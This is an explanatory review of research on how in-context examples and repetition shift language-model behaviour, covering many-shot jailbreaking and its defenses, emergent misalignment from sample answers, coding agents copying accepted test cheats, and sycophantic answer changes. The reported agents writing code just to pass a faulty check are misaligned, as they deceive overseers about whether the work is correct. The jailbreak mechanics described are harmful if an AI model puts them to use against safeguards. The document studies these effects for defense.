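Researchers measure this effect by a response's surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The unit is the nat. A response with a probability of 37% has a surprise of 1 nat, and one with a probability of 2% has a surprise of about 4. Anthropic's researchers found in several models that surprise falls as a power of the number of examples, *n*. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

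$$-\ln P(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the surprise after one example, and the exponent α determines how fast the surprise falls as examples are added. On a log-log plot, the law is a straight line with slope −α.

Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the surprise after one example is 4 nats. Surprise then falls to 2 nats after four examples and 1 nat after sixteen, so the probability of the behavior rises from 2% to 14% to 37%. A defense could raise the starting surprise or lower the exponent. Doubling the starting surprise to 8 nats would increase the number of examples needed to reach 1 nat from 16 to 64, while halving the exponent to 0.25 instead would increase it to 256. Raising the starting surprise only delays the behavior, but if the exponent were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

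### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Web text comes from many kinds of people, so a model can predict it better if it infers what kind of person is writing. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model starts with a probability for each kind of speaker, called a prior, and each example raises the probability of the speakers who would be likely to write it. A chatbot's prior strongly favors a polite assistant, but fifty rude answers in the prompt can outweigh that prior because a polite assistant would be very unlikely to write them.

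Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose there are two kinds of speaker, with priors $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, who show the behavior in any one example with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$. After *n* examples of the behavior, the probability that the next one shows it too is

$$p_n=\frac{\rho_1P_1^{\,n+1}+\rho_2P_2^{\,n+1}}{\rho_1P_1^{\,n}+\rho_2P_2^{\,n}}$$

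Suppose the prior probability of a rude speaker is 1%, and that this speaker answers rudely 80% of the time and the ordinary assistant 10% of the time. The probability of a rude answer is 11% with no rude examples, 15% after one, 37% after two, 69% after three and 78% after four. It rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at 80%. Real examples vary in how informative they are, so the version Arora and colleagues fitted to data multiplies *n* by an adjustable factor.

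They compared this formula with three others. First they trained small models on artificial sequences from five known random processes, fitted each formula to the first 5% of every learning curve, and used it to predict the rest. Then they fitted the formulas to curves from seven released models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are relative to the average probability being predicted.

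| Formula | Error in predicting the rest of the curve, small models | Error in fitting the curve, released models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian formula predicted best in the artificial setting, but on released models most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that the Bayesian account is compatible with how language models behave but do not claim to have proved it.

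Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the account on personality. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The probability *p* of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve, which they describe by its log-odds:

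$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of an example, and δ is a discount on later examples. With *b* = −4 and γ = 1, the persona reaches even odds after 4 examples with no discount, and after 16 if δ is 0.5.

The researchers also shifted the starting odds directly by adding a vector to the model's internal state (activation steering). Their formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples needed for the persona to take over, with a correlation of 0.97. This is strong evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. The held-out data differed in steering strength, so the results don't show that the formula can predict behavior in long prompts from short ones. The formula also fits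 averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

The discount is one part of the formula that fits the Bayesian reading poorly. If examples are independent, the hundredth should count as much as the first, so δ should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier work had shown that evidence accumulates more slowly than that. A discount could still be rational if all the examples come from one source, but they don't derive theirs from any such assumption.

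The order of the examples is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. If a coin has come up heads seven times in ten, the Bayesian forecast for the next flip is the same whichever flips were heads. Language models often change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that this rules out exact Bayesian updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites a related finding that models weight evidence by its position in the context.

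Chlon and colleagues nevertheless found that models can come close to the Bayesian ideal. After 256 random binary digits, and with a small correction to avoid near-zero probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits per digit higher than that of the ideal forecast, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. The Bayesian formula is probably best read as a good summary of average behavior that explains little about how the model computes it.

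### Whether training changes the start or the slope

In Bayesian terms, training could lower the prior for a harmful speaker, or it could change what the examples count as evidence of. If training only lowers the prior, enough examples will overcome it.

Ordinary post-training seems mainly to lower the prior. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The trained version started with a lower probability of harmful answers and of three unwanted personas, but it still adopted these behaviors when given enough examples. Among the small artificial models they studied, larger ones needed more training to suppress a behavior. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers had similarly found that training against such prompts raised the model's starting surprise at the behavior but did not change the slope at which surprise fell as examples were added.

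Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included long series of bad answers followed by a proper one, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. They also tested a filter that removes role markers from a user's message, so that the bad answers in it no longer look like the model's own earlier turns. The table gives the share of acceptable answers after the longest series they tried, which was 28 examples for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar results except on insults with the filter alone, where it accepted 46%.

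| Behavior in the examples | No defense | Filter | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

After training, the surprise of bad answers stayed level or rose slightly with more examples in three of the four sets. In the first set, the surprise still fell slowly, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at about 256 examples. Training did not noticeably weaken in-context learning on a test of working out a rule from examples, and it did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The model therefore seems to have learned to treat examples of misconduct differently from other examples, rather than only to give bad answers a lower prior probability.

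Ackerman and Panickssery think Anthropic's training left the slope unchanged because its data, unlike theirs, did not include prompts that had been through the filter. They report that their own training did not generalize without those prompts. They tested only one small model, with at most 8,192 tokens of context. The filter may also have worked partly because the model was weak, since a larger model might recognize the pattern even without the usual markers.

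*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that needs no training and adds one fixed example of a refused request to the end of every prompt. Harmful answers fell from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from about 10% to just over 4% in both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

More examples didn't always lead to more harmful answers. Without the defense, Llama's rate of harmful answers peaked at 64 examples, although the researchers tried up to 256. At 256, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were only 10.7% and 12.1%. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen2.5-7B's rate at 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another.

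The refusal's position strongly affected Llama's rate. A refusal at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 58.0%, and one in the middle reduced it to 42.5%. A refusal at the end comes after the harmful request rather than among the earlier examples, so it isn't a fair test of the Bayesian account. But the start and middle positions both come before the request, and an account in which order is irrelevant can't explain the difference between their rates.

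Chen and colleagues favor another explanation, in which reading examples works like temporary training. Each harmful example moves the model's internal representation of a request a little further from the region associated with refusal, as a training step on that example would. They observed this drift in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. Their mathematical argument is an approximation, and it fits the defense poorly. In the argument, the added refusal corrects the representation of the harmful request. But a token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so text placed after the request can't change that representation. The refusal must act later, where the model begins its answer.

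### Narrow examples that change unrelated answers

Examples of one kind of bad advice can also affect answers on other subjects. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, when a model trained on a narrow bad behavior began to misbehave much more widely. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights, and attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context.

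Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what triggers this in newer models. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as sample answers for the model to continue. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model given sample answers recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

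Some of the 64 questions touched on money or safety, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 35 that did not. Harmful sample answers still produced misaligned replies 28.6% of the time for finance and 31.4% for sports. Sound advice of similar length produced none, even when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. Misaligned replies required both the harmful content and the request to continue it. This fits the idea that examples are evidence about the speaker, since a document shows only what someone else wrote. Liu and colleagues caution that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern.

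Misaligned answers became less common as the number of examples grew, the opposite of the pattern the power law describes. With financial advice, Gemini gave misaligned answers 40.6% of the time after two examples, 39.7% after eight, 27.4% after sixteen and 7.8% after 64. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts. These figures come from a single set of examples, so the decline may reflect which examples the researchers added as well as how many.

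The effect also varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. The test of those three models used only 32 answers per condition, too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Marking the examples as untrusted evidence in a system message (an instruction from the developer, which takes priority over the user's text) reduced Gemini's misaligned answers from between 40% and 56% to 0 out of 105 in each of four tests.

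### When one accepted example is enough

Agents that work in teams see examples of behavior in one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether they pick up cheating this way. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct solution always failed it. They could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed. Writing code just to pass that test was against the rules, but an automatic check would accept it. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

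Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone could mislead, because some problems may invite cheating more than others, which would put more cheats both in the record and in the next round. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained:

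| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One accepted cheat produced most of the effect, and two more added only 4 to 10 percentage points. The 44% in the first row is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence alone and in 4 of 68 without it.

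In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code, so literal copying can't explain the effect. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat serves both as permission and as a demonstration that cheating works. There is evidence for each. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so acceptance matters, but most agents still cheated. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record cheated. A Bayesian account can accommodate such a strong effect from one example if an accepted cheat is much more likely in a team that tolerates cheating than in one that doesn't.

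Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next if they stayed in the same conversation. With an empty record for the second problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect evidently depended mostly on having the full earlier conversation in the context.

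Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an acceptance label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so whether cheating spreads can depend heavily on the task.

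The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance doesn't extend to all Claude models.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, and a second warning reduced it further. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 if one teammate posted a warning, and 2 if two did. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the check had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

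## The same claim, question or message repeated

A user can also repeat something that neither adds evidence nor shows the model a behavior to imitate. Writing "The answer is C" once tells the model what the user believes, and writing it a thousand more times adds no information. Many people still expect enough repetition to sway the model, and they are partly right, but the effect doesn't come from added evidence.

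### Why the effect of a repeated claim levels off

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied what happens to a model's answer as the number of copies of an assertion in the prompt grows without limit. Each prompt contained a question, *N* copies of the assertion and a cue such as "Answer:". In one, the question was how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served in the US Senate before he died, and the assertion was that "Five" is true.

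They compared the logit of the asserted answer, *a*, with that of the answer the model preferred without the assertion, *b*:

$$g_N=\text{logit}_N(a)-\text{logit}_N(b)$$

The model prefers the asserted answer when $g_N$ is positive. Hu and colleagues prove that $g_N$ approaches a fixed value as the number of copies grows. If every copy counted as new evidence, as each example does in the Bayesian account, $g_N$ would keep rising and the model would eventually prefer the asserted answer on every question.

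Their proof assumes an unlimited context and a model that encodes position only by rotating queries and keys. It extends the idea behind the convergence of a single repeated token to a repeated passage:

1. In the first layer, all copies of a given word in the assertion have the same key and value. They differ only in their distance from the end of the prompt, which makes their attention scores oscillate within fixed bounds.
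2. Averaged over more and more copies, these oscillations settle. Let $\mu_j$ be the long-run average of $e^{\text{score}}$ for the *j*-th of the assertion's *T* tokens, and $v_j$ that token's value. The head's output at the last token of the prompt then converges to

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mu_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mu_j}$$

3. In later layers the copies are no longer identical, because the earliest ones still carry traces of the question. But copies far enough into the run become almost identical to one another, so the same argument works again in each layer up to the last.

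Whether repeating the assertion changes the answer depends on where $g_N$ levels off. Suppose $g_N$ starts at −3, which makes the asserted answer about a twentieth as probable as the original. If $g_N$ levels off at −1, the asserted answer ends up more than a third as probable as the original, which is not enough to overtake it. If it levels off at 1, the asserted answer ends up 2.7 times as probable. Some answers change after one or two copies of the assertion, and others only after a great many. The theorem covers only the final state, so an answer could in principle change and then change back before then.

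The limit in step 2 contains no term for the question, because the question's share of the attention shrinks toward zero as the copies multiply, just as an instruction's does when a long run of one word follows it. This can happen slowly. A 30-token question whose tokens each have an attention score 3 higher than those of a five-token assertion would still keep 11% of the attention after 1,000 copies of the assertion. Hu and colleagues call the limit "query-dependent", but their proof implies that it depends only on the assertion and the last token of the prompt. With unlimited repetition, then, knowing the right answer could not help a model resist the assertion. A model that resists a thousand copies may do so because the question still has some influence at that length.

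### How well the theory predicts real answers

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Falcon3, Mistral, Qwen and Apollo families, on 2,330 questions from three sets. After 1,000 copies, at least 87% of the layers in every model met a loose criterion for having settled. Under the strictest criterion, the share ranged from 34% to 95%, so the models were close to their limits but often had not reached them.

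The researchers then estimated the limit of $g_N$ from the model's internal vectors and used its sign to predict whether the model's preference would change. Averaged over the six models, the predictions were right 80–86% of the time, depending on the number of copies and on whether the original and asserted answers were correct. Accuracy for individual models ranged from 64% to 99%. In two case studies, the same repeated assertion affected models differently, and the estimates matched the outcomes.

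These figures are less impressive than they look because the estimate uses vectors from a run that already contains 500 to 1,000 copies, and therefore partly reconstructs what the model has just computed. It can't predict from a short prompt whether a claim will eventually succeed.

Preferences also changed far more often than they stayed the same. When Mistral 7B started with one wrong answer and the assertion gave another, Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.7% after 1,000 copies and an F1 score of 94.0%. The F1 score combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that were predicted. If the score treats a change as the positive outcome, as is usual, these numbers imply that the preference changed in at least 87% of cases. Always predicting a change would have done about as well. Most of the other models show the same pattern, which suggests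 that few original preferences withstood 1,000 repetitions. Qwen2.5-1.5B provides a harder test because its preferences changed less often. When the assertion was false and the original answer correct, predictions for that model were right 71–76% of the time.

The first few copies seem to have most of the effect. On four benchmarks of persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy), Hu and colleagues compared how often models were wrong after one repetition and after five. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the error rate after five was between 1 and 1.25 times the rate after one. Similarly, the first accepted cheat had most of the effect on Vaid's coding agents.

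### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977 with students who rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Familiarity can also make people rate things as more likable or important, which is called the mere exposure effect. An experiment that measures only truth ratings can't distinguish between these two effects.

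Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for both effects in models that researchers use to simulate social media users. Each model received five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The study collected 336,000 ratings, using 100 statements, many different feeds and, for most models, two temperature settings.

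The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The changes in GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings were not statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and that Qwen has a mere exposure effect, because its ratings rose generally and importance rose most. The two models differ less than these labels imply, because their truth ratings rose by almost the same amount and Qwen's ratings for sentiment and interest rose much less than its ratings for truth. In a separate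 analysis, the estimated gains for a statement that Gemma would have rated 4 when new were 0.88 points in importance and 0.87 in truth.

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings most for the statements it had rated lowest when they were new. According to the same analysis, repetition would raise an initial rating of 2 by about 1.6 points and an initial rating of 6 by only 0.1. Temperature made practically no difference in any model.

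The experiment compares statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all. It includes no statements that appeared once, so it can't show whether the last four appearances added anything to the first. The model had also reacted to the repeated statement in each feed, so a high rating may partly reflect consistency with its own earlier comments. Ratings also depended heavily on the surrounding posts. Differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% for repetition, the quality being rated and the choice of model together.

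A 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings and nothing else in text-davinci-003, a now-retired OpenAI model. The newer results show that this does not hold for language models in general. All four of the newer models are small, so it is unclear how the strongest current models would respond.

### Repetition and the length of the context

Repeating a claim a thousand times also makes the prompt thousands of tokens longer. Hu and colleagues didn't run a comparison with equally long but irrelevant text, so the added length could have caused some of the changes they observed.

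Long contexts can change what models say when the added text is new. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, then asked again after a debate, an attempt at persuasion or a long reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. Models often disagree on these questions, and the researchers chose many of them for that reason. Reading political texts had a smaller effect, and the largest change was 27.2%, for Grok 4.

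Geng and colleagues also varied how much the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two conservative books, longer excerpts generally produced larger shifts in the models' positions. With two progressive ones, a shift usually appeared early or not at all, so length alone doesn't determine the effect. The passages most relevant to a question don't seem to be responsible either, because Grok 4's positions shifted as often as before when the researchers blanked out the 200 most relevant sentences in the conservative texts. The researchers suggest that the overall framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it.

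None of these experiments repeated the same text, so they separate the effects of repetition and length only indirectly. A direct test would give a model three equally long prompts: one with copies of a single claim, one with many different arguments for that claim, and one with irrelevant text. If the first two had the same effect, the model would be treating repetition as evidence.

Models don't always drift further from their instructions as a conversation grows. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a writing task with fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points. Over eight turns, they added requests that increasingly conflicted with the rules, such as making the text more conversational. In a second experiment, the models played customers with a goal, such as booking a flight. At each turn, the researchers measured drift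 as the difference between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which stayed close to its instructions.

Drift went up and down around a level that differed between models, but it did not keep growing. The researchers modeled the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

where $D_t$ is the drift at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, high drift tends to fall and low drift tends to rise, and the two balance at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4. When the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns, it fell to 17.6, so here a repeated instruction helped.

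Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back toward its usual level. But random variation around a constant average would also produce a negative slope, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The safer conclusion is that drift did not build up in these conversations, which lasted no more than about ten turns.

### Asking the same question again

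Users often question an answer without giving a reason to doubt it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then replied nine times with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 40.7% to 30.1%.

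To estimate where accuracy would end up, He and colleagues used a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let *p* be the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong in the next turn, and *q* the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If accuracy at turn *i* is $A_i$, then

$$A_{i+1}=(1-p)A_i+q(1-A_i)$$

and accuracy eventually approaches

$$A_\infty=\frac{q}{p+q}$$

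With *p* = 15% and *q* = 5%, accuracy approaches 25% wherever it starts, so a model that starts at 40% gets worse and one that starts at 10% improves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy started at about 10% and rose by roughly 2 points under the same treatment. Random answer changes help explain this rise, because they can improve a score that low.

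On MathQA, estimated long-run accuracy was lower than initial accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The long-run accuracy is the limit of the formula, which can be far from anything the researchers observed. When Gemini is repeatedly asked "Are you sure?", the formula predicts an eventual fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but accuracy never dropped below 36.4% in the ten turns they ran.

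The losses also seem to come from the challenge rather than from repeating the question. In a control with 500 problems, He and colleagues repeated the question nine times without any challenge, and Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. A user who says "You are wrong" gives no new facts about the problem but does claim that the answer is incorrect. A model that relies on the user's claims has some reason to change its answer, and it has no information that the same message follows correct answers too.

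Some models lost much less accuracy than others when they were told "You are wrong" and given a reworded version of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on MathQA fell from 80.4% to 50.0%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%. The comparison is rough because the two models took different tests, and He and colleagues had no budget for the repeated runs that would show how much of each change was due to chance.

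Repeating a question within a single prompt also does little by itself. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models questions from three reading-comprehension datasets, with each question written once, three times or five times. No difference was statistically significant. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B answering without the accompanying text.

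### When repeating the prompt helps

Repeating a whole prompt can improve answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, each prompt either once or twice in a row. When they told the models not to reason before answering, the repeated prompts did significantly better than the single ones in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

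Their explanation is that tokens can't attend to later ones, so when a question follows a list, the model processes the list without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, including the question. The gains fit this account. They were larger when the answer options came before the question than after it, and largest on two tasks designed to show the effect. On one of these, giving the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

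Leviathan and colleagues also controlled for length by adding periods until the prompt was as long as a repeated one. This did not improve accuracy, so the benefit must come from the repeated content.

One of Shaier and colleagues' results fits this explanation less well. They put the question both before and after the text, so the model could use the question while processing the text, but accuracy was no better than with the question only at the end. Perhaps seeing the question first helps little in reading comprehension, because the model can find the relevant sentence when it reaches the question at the end. On one of the three sets, most models already scored above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

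The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repeating the prompt then helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by restating the question, which already gives them a second copy. Their tests date from early 2025 and cover only text, so they don't show whether repeating an image would help.

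### A conversation that consists only of "hi"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes what happens when a user repeatedly sends "hi". The company lists the results among its impressions of the model's character, and none of them is a safety failure.

For earlier models, Anthropic reports only single, informal tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding, then answered each further message with "[No response]". Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number as the count went up, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

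Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic tested this way on a larger scale. For about seven turns, it typically remarked on the pattern and seemed confused by it. It then settled on a form of entertainment, such as a newsletter or a serial story, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. In one conversation, eleven animals from a land called "Hi-topia" set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Many replies invited the user to say "hi" again or tried to get a different message. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis, or to "hi".

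The user's messages were identical, but the model's own stories soon made up most of the context, so it was not very repetitive. That may be why the replies stayed varied for so long. Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires that only copies appear between the question and the final cue.

When two copies of the same model talk with no task, the conversation can end in a similar way. Anthropic found that 57% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 dwindled into exchanges of single emojis. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the copies couldn't end the conversation.

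## Agents that repeat an action that has failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines why small models repeat a call right after it returns an error. In one test, an agent using the model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the result in a file. It used the conversion tool correctly and got 54.6806. Its next call, to the tool that writes files, returned an error, apparently because the model had written the text to save as a piece of code, `str(54.6806)`. It then made exactly the same call four more times and ran out of steps.

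Most agents run in a cycle:

1. A program around the model, called a harness, assembles a context from the instructions, the task and the history so far.
2. The model writes a tool call.
3. The harness runs the call and gets back a result or an error message.
4. The harness adds both the call and the result to the history, and the cycle starts again.

If $C_t$ is the context at step *t*, $a_t$ the call and $o_t$ the result, then

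$$C_{t+1}=C_t\oplus(a_t,o_t)$$

where ⊕ means "followed by". Developers keep error messages in the history because a model should be able to learn from them. But the same step also puts the failed call into the context word for word, where induction heads can copy it. The history becomes a series of examples, each with a situation and the call that followed it. After a failure the situation has hardly changed, so the failed call is often the closest example available.

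The same thing may happen over longer runs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta had two language models manage simulated resources. The models often did well at first, then began to switch back and forth between actions for no good reason, although their contexts were far from full. The researchers hypothesize that one cause may be "self-imitation drift", in which a model predicts its next action from the pattern of its recent ones instead of from its instructions.

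### How a recorded failure affects the next call

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Each test took a correct call and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. Gumaan then compared the probability of the faulty call *a* before the attempt with its probability after the history recorded the call and its error message *o*:

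$$G=\ln P(a\mid C)-\ln P(a\mid C\oplus(a,o))$$

*G* is positive if the error message makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative in all six models and averaged −17.38 nats, or about −1.03 nats per token. At these averages, each token of the faulty call became about 2.8 times as probable, and the whole call about 35 million times as probable.

The effect on behavior was much smaller than that number suggests, because the faulty calls were extremely improbable to begin with. Under greedy decoding, no model would have written the faulty call before the attempt, but afterwards the models would have written it in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 27–43% for the three SmolLM2 models and 0–3% for two Qwen models and Llama 3.2 1B.

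To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the call with this neutral reply raised the log-probability of a repeat by 9.91 nats, and the real error message added another 4.00. Overall, the call accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second set of tests on repairing short Python programs, the error message made a repeat slightly less likely, but this effect was much smaller than that of copying.

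Gumaan also changed how the history recorded the failure. The table shows how each change affected the log-probability of a repeat, averaged over two models.

| Change to the record | Effect, nats | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.11 |
| Longer message with a hint | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.08 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
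| Failed step moved earlier in the history | −0.88 | −1.41 to −0.37 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 | 2.95 to 3.72 |
| The same call fails three times | +4.03 | 3.60 to 4.48 |
| Description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 | −18.00 to −14.76 |

Agents were more likely to repeat a failed call when the context held more copies of it, while the wording of the error message hardly mattered. An error message that quoted the call, as Python's often do, made a repeat about twice as likely. Removing the call's text had by far the largest effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well as a description of the error, so the benefit comes from removing the text, not from explaining the error better.

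### Comparing the remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 tasks by itself, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. With the standard history, the model solved 42% of the tasks, and 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same run.

| What the harness does | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
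| Records the failed call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Records the call but bans the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses both the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

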